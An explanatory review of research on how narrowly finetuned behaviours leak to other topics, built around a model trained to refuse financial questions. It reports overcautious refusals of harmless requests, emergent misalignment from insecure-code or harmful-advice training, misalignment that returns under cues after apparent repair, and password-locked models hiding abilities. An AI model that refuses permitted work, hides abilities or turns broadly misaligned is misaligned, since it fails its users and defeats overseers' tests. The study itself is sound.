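Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely off-topic behaviour follows on-topic behaviour. They finetuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, tested them on others, and varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data. For each pair of subjects, the results fell roughly on one line:

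$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{off}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{on})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences between rates near 0% or near 100%. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the off-topic rate rises with the on-topic rate. The line was much the same across models, although it predicted sycophancy better than unsafe advice for a model left out of the fit.

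A model trained to flatter people who asked legal questions flattered people who asked about medicine, finance, security or sports at about the same rate, which is what an unconditional rule would produce. Unsafe advice usually spread less than sycophancy did. Neither result shows how the office's model would respond to a request for soup, because the sycophancy tests all concerned advice and the trained behaviours weren't refusals.

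Limiting the size of the weight change did little to stop unsafe advice from spreading to other topics. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, varying the LoRA rank or the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, changed the slope by at most 0.13. This fits the view that the general rule requires a smaller weight change than the narrow one, because limiting the size would then not favor the narrow rule.

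The choice of layers had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers, the slope for unsafe advice was lower at the top of the model than at the bottom for all ten pairs of subjects. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the bottom three layers and 0.37 for the top three. If the on-topic rate rose from 50% to 90% and the off-topic rate started at 10%, the off-topic rate would rise to 32% with the steeper slope and 21% with the shallower one.

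Whether a general rule is easier to learn may therefore depend on which weights training can change. But sycophancy spread equally whether Mukherjee and colleagues trained the top or the bottom layers, and they don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice. An office could test the method on its refusals, though the sycophancy result is a reason not to expect too much.

### Selecting a character the model already has

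A general rule may also be easier to learn because the model already represents it. Models learn to imitate many kinds of speakers during pretraining. If one of these speakers would naturally give the answers in the training set, finetuning only has to make the model imitate that speaker more, which also brings out the speaker's other habits.

The bird-name experiment fits this explanation, because a nineteenth-century writer would use the old names and share the period's other assumptions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reproduced a similar result, in which a model trained to pair numbers with places ("Danzig" for 91) expressed German nationalism unprompted, although the training data contained no nationalist text.

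In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many features that people can try to interpret. After finetuning the model on incorrect advice, they selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then strengthened each feature in the original model to see which ones caused misalignment.

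The strongest of the resulting features was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and several others responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the first feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the finetuned models. The proposed explanation is that amplifying these characters lowers the training loss by making the bad advice more probable, but the characters also behave badly on other subjects.

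Misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had learned to write insecure code for 35 more steps on correct health advice, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%. We would expect this if a single character produced the answers on many subjects. Training on secure code removed slightly more misalignment, but it also removed more of the habit of writing insecure code. The health data therefore suppressed the spread and left more of the narrow habit, which is roughly what the office wants. A short second round of training on ordinary off-topic answers might do the same for refusals, but this experiment didn't test that.

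OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most. The feature with the largest drop was most active on the marker that opens every assistant message and seemed to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. Weakening such features in the original model often did little harm, so losing the assistant character doesn't seem enough to produce a malicious one.

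This finding connects the character view with the shared-text view, because a character could take effect through a marker that appears in every conversation. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new character suppresses the default one, but the experiments covered only misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same combination of stronger bad characters and weaker assistant features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that caused misalignment and found many stories about villains and domination.

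The characters available to a model seem to depend on the model's state. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes the same insecure-code finetuning applied to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The paper conjectures that the representations needed for this kind of spread can break and recover during pretraining. If so, inspecting the training data alone could not show how far a habit will spread.

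### How selection could spread a refusal

We can treat a model as a mixture of characters, where character $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_i(y \mid x)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y \mid x)$$

Suppose that training multiplies each character's weight by the probability that the character gives to the target, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Gradient descent doesn't work exactly this way, but the calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows how selection would change the weights.

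| Character | Starting weight | Refuses financial questions | Refuses recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 99% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Nervous assistant | 1% | 60% | 20% |

Each financial refusal multiplies the odds of the nervous assistant over the ordinary one by 30. After three examples, the nervous assistant has more than 99% of the weight, and the model refuses about a fifth of recipe requests.

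We can add a third character, a compliance officer who refuses 98% of financial questions and no recipes, with a starting weight of one in a million. The compliance officer fits each example 1.6 times better than the nervous assistant does and would overtake it after 19 examples. With 500 examples, the leak would disappear. But if the nervous assistant also refused 98% of financial questions, the compliance officer would never catch up. On the character view, then, leakage should last only if the model has no suitable narrow character, or if a broad one fits the data about as well.

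In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which refusals do spread by selection. They first taught Gemma 3 1B to answer as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels.

They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero because the model refused every B question. The second stage had no B questions and never rewarded a refusal, so the refusals came from answering as Alice. The same pattern appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

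The experiment shows that this can happen with refusal, but its setup was artificial because Barzdukas and colleagues created the characters and gave each one its refusals. They also used reinforcement learning, whereas the office would use supervised examples. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary chat models contain a character who refuses requests about both finance and soup.

### A cautious or tool-reliant character

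For the financial model, the most plausible candidate is a cautious character. Nadaf's results hint that models represent such a character. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 expected for random sets.

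The model therefore seems to represent the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers in a similar way across subjects. Training on bad advice moves it towards the reckless end. Training it to refuse financial questions might move it towards the cautious end, but this is a guess, since Nadaf trained his models on harmful data.

One way to test the guess is to look for habits the office never trained. A model with a cautious character would probably add more safety warnings to recipes and hesitate over questions about climbing or medicine, even where it didn't refuse. If the stock sentence about financial questions spread to other topics but nothing else changed, a cautious character would be a poor explanation.

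For abstention, the character might be someone who distrusts their own memory. The TriviaQA models tuned by Yang and colleagues abstained on some factual questions they could have answered but hardly changed on creative writing, which fits either this character or a plain habit of abstaining on factual questions. To distinguish these, an evaluator could ask a tuned model how confident it is in the answers it does give. A character who distrusts their memory should report less confidence even in correct answers.

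The medical habit fits the character view less well, since calling a tool is weak evidence of personality. But finetuning on Chung and colleagues' 100 Lean searches restored tool use on unrelated subjects, in a model derived from one that had used tools well. The finetuning probably revived something the model already represented, as the character view would predict, but this could be a general mode of using tools rather than a character. One test would be to measure the assistant feature that OpenAI identified on soup questions. If it stayed as active as before while unnecessary searches increased, a change of character would be a less likely cause.

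### Concept ablation

If a habit spreads by way of a character, one remedy is to make that character unavailable during finetuning. This is the idea behind concept ablation finetuning, the alternative to extra data mentioned earlier. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the directions for the unwanted concept, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the software replaces each activation $h$ at chosen layers with

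$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

This removes the part of $h$ that lies along those directions. Training can no longer lower the loss by using the concept, so the model has to fit the examples another way. But the researcher has to know in advance which concept to remove.

Nadaf tested a version of this with the directions that separate reckless from cautious speakers. Removing them reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, which is further evidence that they affect the behaviour directly.

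The method also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and Nadaf's score for how well it had learnt the bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. This score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made every answer better aligned would lower both. Giving reckless advice on one subject may also be part of being a reckless character, in which case removing the character would necessarily remove the advice.

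The timing and form of the intervention also matter. When Nadaf removed the directions only while an already finetuned model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. Removing them from the weight updates during training, instead of from the activations, had almost no effect. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad character during finetuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering.

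The hardest step for the office would be choosing what to remove. Removing the directions for refusal in general would probably stop the financial model from learning to refuse finance. Removing a broader sense of caution might leave the refusals intact, if the model can refuse without it. The medical habit may be a better candidate, because harmless finetuning kept its full effect when Nadaf removed the same directions in his experiment. But removing a character would reduce unnecessary searches only if a character was causing them.

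## The view that the experiments exaggerate or misplace the effect

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model on one uniform dataset. Companies that build chat models mix many kinds of data in the later stages of training, so a set of financial refusals would sit among examples of cooking advice, code and translation. Some researchers therefore doubt that we can learn much about deployed models from such narrow experiments. Some also doubt the tests, because the measured rate of the trained behavior can depend on how closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts in ways unrelated to topic.

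### The realism objection

*Narrow finetuning is different*, a post by researchers who have used narrow finetuning in their own work, gives several reasons for caution. One, discussed earlier, is that narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour unspecified. Another is salience, meaning that a model trained on a single subject may come to represent that subject too strongly everywhere. The researchers also suspect that narrow learning is fragile, and that it survives a change of context less well than ordinary learning and carries over less to related tasks.

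Missing data and salience would make a narrow experiment overstate leakage, but fragility could make the experiment understate how far the same habit would spread if learnt in ordinary training.

The post's evidence for salience is an anecdote. One author had finetuned models on synthetic documents to make them believe false facts, and the models sometimes brought up those facts in situations only loosely related to them. An unpublished analysis of the models' activations found signs of the facts even before anyone asked a relevant question. When he and his collaborators mixed generic data into the training set, the new models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less salient.

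The evidence for fragility is mainly a comment by a researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a toy comparison, a lock added by finetuning was more fragile than one trained in from scratch. The researcher guessed that recovering a hidden ability takes two to ten times as many examples as the original experiments suggested.

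The objection has less force for the office, which would deploy a narrowly finetuned model, so a narrow experiment is a fairly realistic test of its plan. The post accepts this point about customers of finetuning services. The objection matters more to a company that wants to add 500 financial refusals to a million other examples. Another commenter replied that all training after pretraining is narrow to some extent, and was told that researchers' datasets are narrower still.

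### Traces of the topic in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested the salience claim properly. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after narrow finetuning and compared the activations in a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference over the $N$ samples:

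$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_n)\right)$$

The web text was unrelated to the finetuning data, so if finetuning had affected only its own topic, the average difference should have contained no sign of that topic.

They read the difference in two main ways. With a technique called Patchscope, they inserted the difference into the model's processing of a short neutral prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. They also steered the finetuned model with a scaled copy of the difference while it answered unrelated chat prompts. The 33 finetuned models they tested had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included some trained on false facts, some trained on harmful advice and some trained to play a word-guessing game.

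Between 20% and 80% of the top words from Patchscope were relevant to the finetuning topic. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered, the same model answered a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth shares. But steering exaggerates the trace of finetuning, because the researchers chose the greatest strength at which the text stayed coherent. Without steering, the model might have told an ordinary joke.

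Minder and colleagues also had a second language model use the results to identify what each finetuned model had been trained on. With the results and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad objective in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To check, they replaced the part of each finetuned activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

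$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{finetuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

Replacing the activations along the trace's direction raised the loss on the finetuning data in all three models, so the trace had been improving predictions there. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models, so the trace had been making predictions worse. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing its activations along other directions also disturbed the model.

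A trace of this kind could contribute to leakage. If the office's model always represents finance a little, whatever part of the model triggers refusals may respond to every question as if it were slightly financial. This is an inference, because Minder and colleagues measured activations and topics but didn't test whether models with stronger traces show their trained behaviour more often on other subjects.

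### What mixing in other data does to the traces

Minder and colleagues then kept 40,000 synthetic documents about false facts in the training set and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of documents and web samples, the second language model's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising only the general topic.

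In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in even the smallest amount of other data reduced the trace to the level of a model that had not been finetuned, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. That belief fell much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. Some of the improvement in Llama may therefore mean only that it had learnt less, although this is a poor explanation for the other two models.

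The added web text did not demonstrate how to answer a question, so it probably worked by breaking the constant link with one subject. A contrast example does this too, and also shows the model where to behave normally. The office might therefore benefit somewhat from adding unrelated text to its refusals, but that would be an unwise substitute for recipes with proper answers.

Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no trace. Models adapted to a broader domain showed intermediate traces that were partly detectable. This is good evidence that training on a uniform dataset leaves a stronger trace than mixed training does. Habits may still spread under mixed training, because a habit could attach to something less obvious than a topic present in every example.

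### A change of prompt can look like a change in the model

Suppose the office trains its financial model under one system prompt and tests it under both that prompt and another. If the model refuses 12% of off-topic queries under the training prompt and 5% under the other, while the original model refuses 2% under both, then leakage is 10 points under the training prompt and 3 under the other, although the weights are the same.

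Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that differences of this kind have distorted research on how finetuned behaviours spread. They call a behaviour conditionalized to a pattern if it is substantially stronger when the prompt contains that pattern than across varied prompts without it. The pattern might be a fixed system prompt, a repeated phrase or the formatting markers around a message.

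Their main example is a technique for stopping a model from learning an unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposed asking for the trait in the training prompts, then removing that instruction when testing the model. If every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, a model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learns to write in capitals but still answers in English. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to make it a general habit.

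But the technique also makes the test prompt different from the training prompt. Riché and Warncke point out that this difference alone could weaken anything the model learnt, including traits the developer wanted to keep. They reran or extended seven published set-ups with two extra controls. In one, the training prompt contained an irrelevant statement, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In the other, they reworded the inoculation prompt, usually thousands of times, so that no single piece of text appeared throughout the training data. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

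| What the training data taught | Irrelevant prompt weakened traits | Inoculation also weakened the wanted trait | Rewording brought back the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
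| Gaming a stated scoring rule | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Python solutions that game their tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but sometimes toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the medical, code and scoring-rule set-ups, the "wanted" trait was the narrow behaviour in the data and the unwanted one was general misalignment.

Rewording the inoculation prompt worked best in the style experiments. With one fixed prompt against capital letters, the model also learned almost none of the French it was supposed to learn. With many rewordings, it learned the French and still avoided writing in capitals. In most other set-ups, however, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. In the scoring-rule set-up, it removed most of the protection against general misalignment.

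A smaller change to the system prompt is more worrying for anyone measuring leakage. Riché and Warncke trained one model on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt and another under "You are a helpful assistant", then tested both under the second prompt. The model trained under Qwen's default was significantly less misaligned, even though neither prompt mentions code or bad behaviour and many evaluators would treat them as interchangeable.

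The results don't show how much of inoculation's apparent success comes from the change of prompt. Rewording the prompt removes the fixed pattern but may also weaken real inoculation, so the trait's return can't be attributed entirely to either cause. Some inoculation prompts also asked for exactly what the training answers contained, which left the model with little to learn. Riché and Warncke used one training run per data point and say the size of the effect depends strongly on the set-up. With Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts helped the traits spread to other questions. In the session-number experiment described earlier, removing a fixed prompt made little difference to misalignment.

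There is also evidence that inoculation does more than make the training prompt different from the test prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared prompts that ask for the bad trait with placebo prompts in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strongest prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait worked better than the placebos. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was also present during the test, and a difference between training and test prompts can't explain that part.

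### Unintended habits in mixed training data

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models trained on varied data often apply a habit in the wrong place, which weakens the realism objection. Companies assemble training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Incidental features of a chunk, such as vocabulary or formatting, can coincide with the behaviour, and the model may learn to respond to those features.

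To find such cases, they built a tool called SURF, which needs only the ability to send prompts to a model. The user writes a description of the failure to look for, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF starts from a large collection of prompt attributes, for example "the query is in Russian" or "the query is about cars". It picks up to five at random, has a language model write a prompt that fits them all, and sends the prompt to the model under test. A judge scores how badly the answer fails, from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

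$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j$$

where $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind stored prompt $j$ and $s_j$ is its score. An attribute behind three stored prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240, so the next round would pick it four times as often as an attribute with a weight of 60. After several rounds, the search concentrates on combinations that reliably cause the failure.

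The second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data, so it works only when the data are available. It takes a failed answer and identifies the features that made it a failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". It then finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training set and counts how often each attribute appears in the corresponding questions. The likely trigger is the attribute of the failed question that appears most often among them.

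One of SURF's findings closely resembles the office's problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request and called it dangerous and probably illegal, apparently because the function names contained "invoice" and "voucher". Murray and colleagues couldn't inspect Claude's training data, so they could only guess at the cause.

The researchers could inspect the data for Tülu 3. In several training examples, the assistant declined to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the finished model refused various harmless questions about that phone. One set of mathematics problems led to false tool calls. In that set, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. 65% of its answers used a Python algebra package, which Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing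 their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often and got more answers wrong because it made up the package's output.

Tülu 3 was trained on about 250 examples that correct questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. It then also denied some true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test what caused these denials, Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of the corrections and of similar questions about true inventions. Removing the corrections or adding true inventions made the model deny fewer true claims, and it still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Removing the rest of CoCoNot, the collection that contained the corrections, also made it deny fewer true claims, so the habit depended on other training data too.

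Diverse data therefore don't prevent habits from spreading, and neither does model size, since the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 all learnt unintended habits of this kind. But the results are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in normal use, because SURF searches for prompts that cause failures rather than sampling users' questions. For four of the six commercial models tested, all 75 prompts SURF returned in its search for wrongful refusals were real failures, compared with only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The failures did persist when the researchers reworded the prompts, typically at rates of tens of per cent.

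Tests that ask a single question, with no system prompt or earlier conversation, may also overstate how often a deployed model with a long system prompt would fail. Claude models failed much less often when given Anthropic's published system prompts. Tülu 3 denied true facts less often when almost any earlier exchange came before the question, even when the earlier exchanges were themselves denials.

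### Models that look repaired

Test prompts can also make leakage look smaller than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of repairing or preventing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. The treated models gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but many gave such answers when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the training data in format, framing or subject.

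When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a format similar to the code examples. Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless examples, the rate with that system prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

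The cue brought back more than the narrow behaviour. The questions were still about general subjects, and the bad answers ranged as widely as in ordinary emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that narrow training teaches both a general tendency and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that these repairs mainly reduce the general one.

For inoculated models, even prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could bring back the behaviour the models were inoculated against. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts do this. Prompts are more likely to do so if they put the model into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. An evaluator therefore can't find every trigger by listing phrases from the training set. *Don't Inoculate Everything*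 (2026) tries to narrow the range of triggers during training by giving the harmless examples a mixture of neutral, unrelated and contradictory system prompts.

These experiments concern harmful behaviour, and refusals may behave differently. But an office that adds recipes to its training examples of financial refusals is using the first of the three repairs. In the work of Kaczér and colleagues, a few hundred ordinary examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment from general answers. Dubiński and colleagues point out that some may have remained where the test questions could not detect it.

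As with near and far queries, the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of queries. Suppose the office's model refuses 20% of the off-topic queries that resemble the training examples in some way other than topic, and 0.5% of the rest. A test set without these lookalikes gives an off-topic refusal rate of 0.5%. If they make up a tenth of the off-topic queries staff type, the rate in use is 2.45%, nearly five times as high.

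### What a leakage test has to vary

The office should vary the form of its queries separately from their topic. If its 500 training questions are mostly short requests for advice that begin "Should I", the test could include queries like these:

| | Worded like the training questions | Worded differently |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Should I move my savings into index funds? | Compare index funds with a savings account over ten years, as a table |
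| Cooking | Should I add the lentils before the carrots? | Lentil soup recipe for six, metric units |

If the model refuses the first cooking question but not the second, its refusals depend partly on the wording. If it answers the second financial question, its refusals haven't spread as far within the topic as the office wanted. A test set that compares only the top left and bottom right cells would miss both faults and make the model look almost perfect.

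The queries should also be run under more than one system prompt. The office's decision depends on the rate under the prompt that staff will use, but testing the training prompt and an unrelated neutral prompt as well would show how much the result depends on the prompt. The original model has to answer under each prompt too, and some queries should follow a few earlier messages, as in the tool-calling tests.

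Comparing two training methods requires more care if one of them changes the training prompts. Suppose the office trains a second model with an unusual system prompt, tests it without the prompt and finds less leakage. It should then train a third model with an irrelevant prompt and a fourth with many rewordings of the unusual one. If the irrelevant prompt lowers leakage just as much, the unusual prompt's content probably didn't matter.

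To find out what would happen in a company's mixed training, a researcher has to train one model on the 500 refusals alone and others on the same 500 mixed with increasing amounts of general data, showing every model each refusal equally often. If the on-topic and off-topic refusal rates fell together as general data was added, dilution would have weakened the habit as a whole. If only the off-topic rate fell, the researcher should repeat the test with queries that imitate the refusal examples before concluding that the habit no longer spreads.

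No fixed list of queries will cover every accidental cue. The office could use a search like SURF to find non-financial questions that its model refuses, starting from attributes of its own training questions. It should report these results separately from the off-topic rate, because the search selects for the worst cases.

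## Where the views part, and whether the trade-off can be avoided

All four views can explain why a model trained to refuse financial questions also refuses others. Their predictions differ more when the training data or the test prompt changes. Suppose the office has found leakage in its financial model and tries four changes, one at a time. It adds ordinary answers on one other topic, cooking, to the training set. It alters the system prompt and chat markers at test time. It replaces the training questions with ones more plainly about finance. Finally, it mixes the 500 refusals into a large, varied training set.

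The table shows what each view predicts for leakage. Proponents rarely spell these predictions out, so most of them are inferences.

| Change | The data leave the boundary unstated | The habit attaches to shared text | A general rule is easier to learn | The experiments exaggerate or misplace the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking examples added | Falls for cooking and similar queries, much less for queries near finance | Falls on most topics, because the same markers now also precede ordinary answers | Falls on most topics, because refusing everything now fits the data badly | Falls on standard test queries, but less on ones worded like the refusals |
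| Template altered at test time | Little change | Falls | Little change | Falls, perhaps along with the on-topic rate, even if the alteration is trivial |
| Plainer financial questions | Little change | Little change | Falls | May seem to fall, if test queries now look less like the training questions |
| Large varied mix | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls on ordinary queries, but survives on accidental lookalikes |

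The large mix is the least informative test because every view predicts some improvement. The cooking examples are more useful, provided the office measures each topic separately. If refusals of gardening questions fell as much as refusals of recipes, the unstated boundary would be a poor explanation on its own. Plainer questions are the best test of the third view because no other view predicts that they would produce a real fall in refusals.

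### Which views can hold together

The first three views explain different things and could all be true. The data may permit a broad refusal, the model may tend toward it because it is easier to learn, and training may then store it in the chat markers. If so, contrast examples would work whichever of these mattered most.

The main conflict is between the third view and the strongest form of the fourth. If a model refuses a cooking question only because it begins "Should I", it has learnt a condition for refusing, although the wrong one. A model that had learnt to refuse everything would refuse the question however it was worded. A single model could still have a weak general tendency to refuse and a stronger one for questions that look like the training examples.

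### Tests that come close

Nobody seems to have made all four changes to a model trained to refuse, abstain or call a tool on one topic. The colour experiment by Azarbal and colleagues fits the first view of contrast examples fairly well, since examples using words from one category didn't reliably protect the other categories.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such tests. A difference in response length between the datasets accounted for much of why a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A refusal is one sentence and a recipe may be a page, so the office should try short ordinary answers as well as long ones before concluding that the topic made the difference.

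The nearest test for the template is Loos and Eberle's cache swap, whose effect depended on how strongly they had trained the model. They cite other work in which reusing a cache also removed intended safety behaviour, so anyone who tries a swap on the financial model should check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

The experiment with odd system prompts tested a more obvious topic, in a way. Its nonsense phrase worked about as well as its medical label, which fits the fourth view better than the third. For varied data, Dubiński and colleagues brought misalignment back with a cue, which also fits the fourth view, though their result concerns harmful answers instead of refusals.

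### Answering one domain and refusing the rest

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest test of contrast examples with refusals, though it addresses the reverse of the office's problem. The researchers wanted a model to answer queries in one domain and refuse everything else, which they call scoping. A shop might want this for an assistant that should discuss its products but not write code.

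They defined domains by kind of task, such as summarising or judging the sentiment of a review. The usual training set had 2,048 prompts to answer and 2,048 to refuse, with "I cannot answer that." as the target for every refusal. They then tested the model on tasks in the domain, on outside tasks from the training set and on outside tasks it hadn't seen. They compared six methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

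- a system prompt that names the domain and tells the model to refuse other requests
- supervised finetuning
- DPO, the form of preference training mentioned earlier
- circuit breakers, which train the model's activations on unwanted queries to point away from their original direction, while holding those on wanted queries still
- finetuning followed by circuit breakers
- a classifier that decides whether the model should see the query at all

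The table gives refusal rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct in two experiments. In the first, the domain was six kinds of language task, such as summarising and story writing, and the training refusals covered mathematics and program execution. The second experiment swapped the two groups. The unseen tasks were question answering and a set of general requests, including recipes. All the trained models also had the system prompt.

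| Refusal rate, language domain / mathematics domain | Tasks in the domain | Outside tasks seen in training | Unseen outside tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Supervised finetuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| DPO | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Finetuning, then circuit breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
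| Classifier | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Yunis and colleagues see the low refusal rates on unseen tasks after finetuning as a failure, but for the office they are encouraging, because the model didn't refuse everything even though half its training examples were refusals. Compared with the system prompt alone, finetuning lowered refusals on unseen tasks by 14 points in the first experiment and raised them by 24 in the second. The second experiment had more varied refusals and fewer kinds of ordinary answer, and either could explain the difference. The system prompt told the model to refuse the unseen tasks, so these results don't cleanly measure leakage.

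Circuit breakers look better in the table than they would to a user, because they usually break the model's output into repetitive text that the detector counts as a refusal. The response to one request for a letter ended by repeating "words words TV". An office that wants to tell staff why the model can't answer would need to add a proper message.

The appendices to a longer 2024 version cover a finer boundary, where the model should perform one kind of summarising or sentiment task and refuse the other kinds. Yunis and colleagues found that every method except the system prompt worked well for refusing those other kinds when the training set included examples of them. Without those examples, finetuning did worse, while the classifier and the circuit breakers could still work well. This agrees with the evidence that contrast examples need to come from close to the boundary.

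The longer version also reports that supervised finetuning and DPO changed the model's representations only towards the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. This fits the idea that refusals attach to the markers after the question. But the analysis lined prompts up by their last tokens and cut them to the length of the shortest, so it could have missed changes at the start of longer prompts.

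### A separate topic classifier

Everything so far assumes that the finetuned model must learn where the topic ends. The office could instead keep the original model and put a topic classifier in front of it. If the classifier flags a query as financial, the software returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the original model answers.

Suppose the classifier flags a share $h$ of financial queries and a share $f$ of off-topic ones, and the original model would refuse a share $r_{\text{on}}$ or $r_{\text{off}}$ of the queries it receives. If the flags are unrelated to the original model's refusals, then

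$$\text{on} = h + (1-h)\,r_{\text{on}}, \qquad \text{off} = f + (1-f)\,r_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{leakage} = f\,(1-r_{\text{off}})$$

If the original refusal rate is 2%, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of off-topic queries causes just under one percentage point of leakage. The trade-off remains, but it now depends on one small component that the office can test and adjust separately.

The classifier used by Yunis and colleagues takes the language model's activations as input. For each layer, it averages the activations over all tokens except the first, then scales the average to length 1. A small neural network takes the averages from all layers and decides whether to accept the query. Training changes only this small network.

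Swapping the classifier's two outputs turns their task into the office's. In the language-task experiment, the swapped classifier would have caught 81% of queries in the domain and wrongly flagged 9% of queries on unseen tasks. In the mathematics experiment, it would have caught 96% and wrongly flagged 7%. It would have flagged none of the outside tasks that were in its training data.

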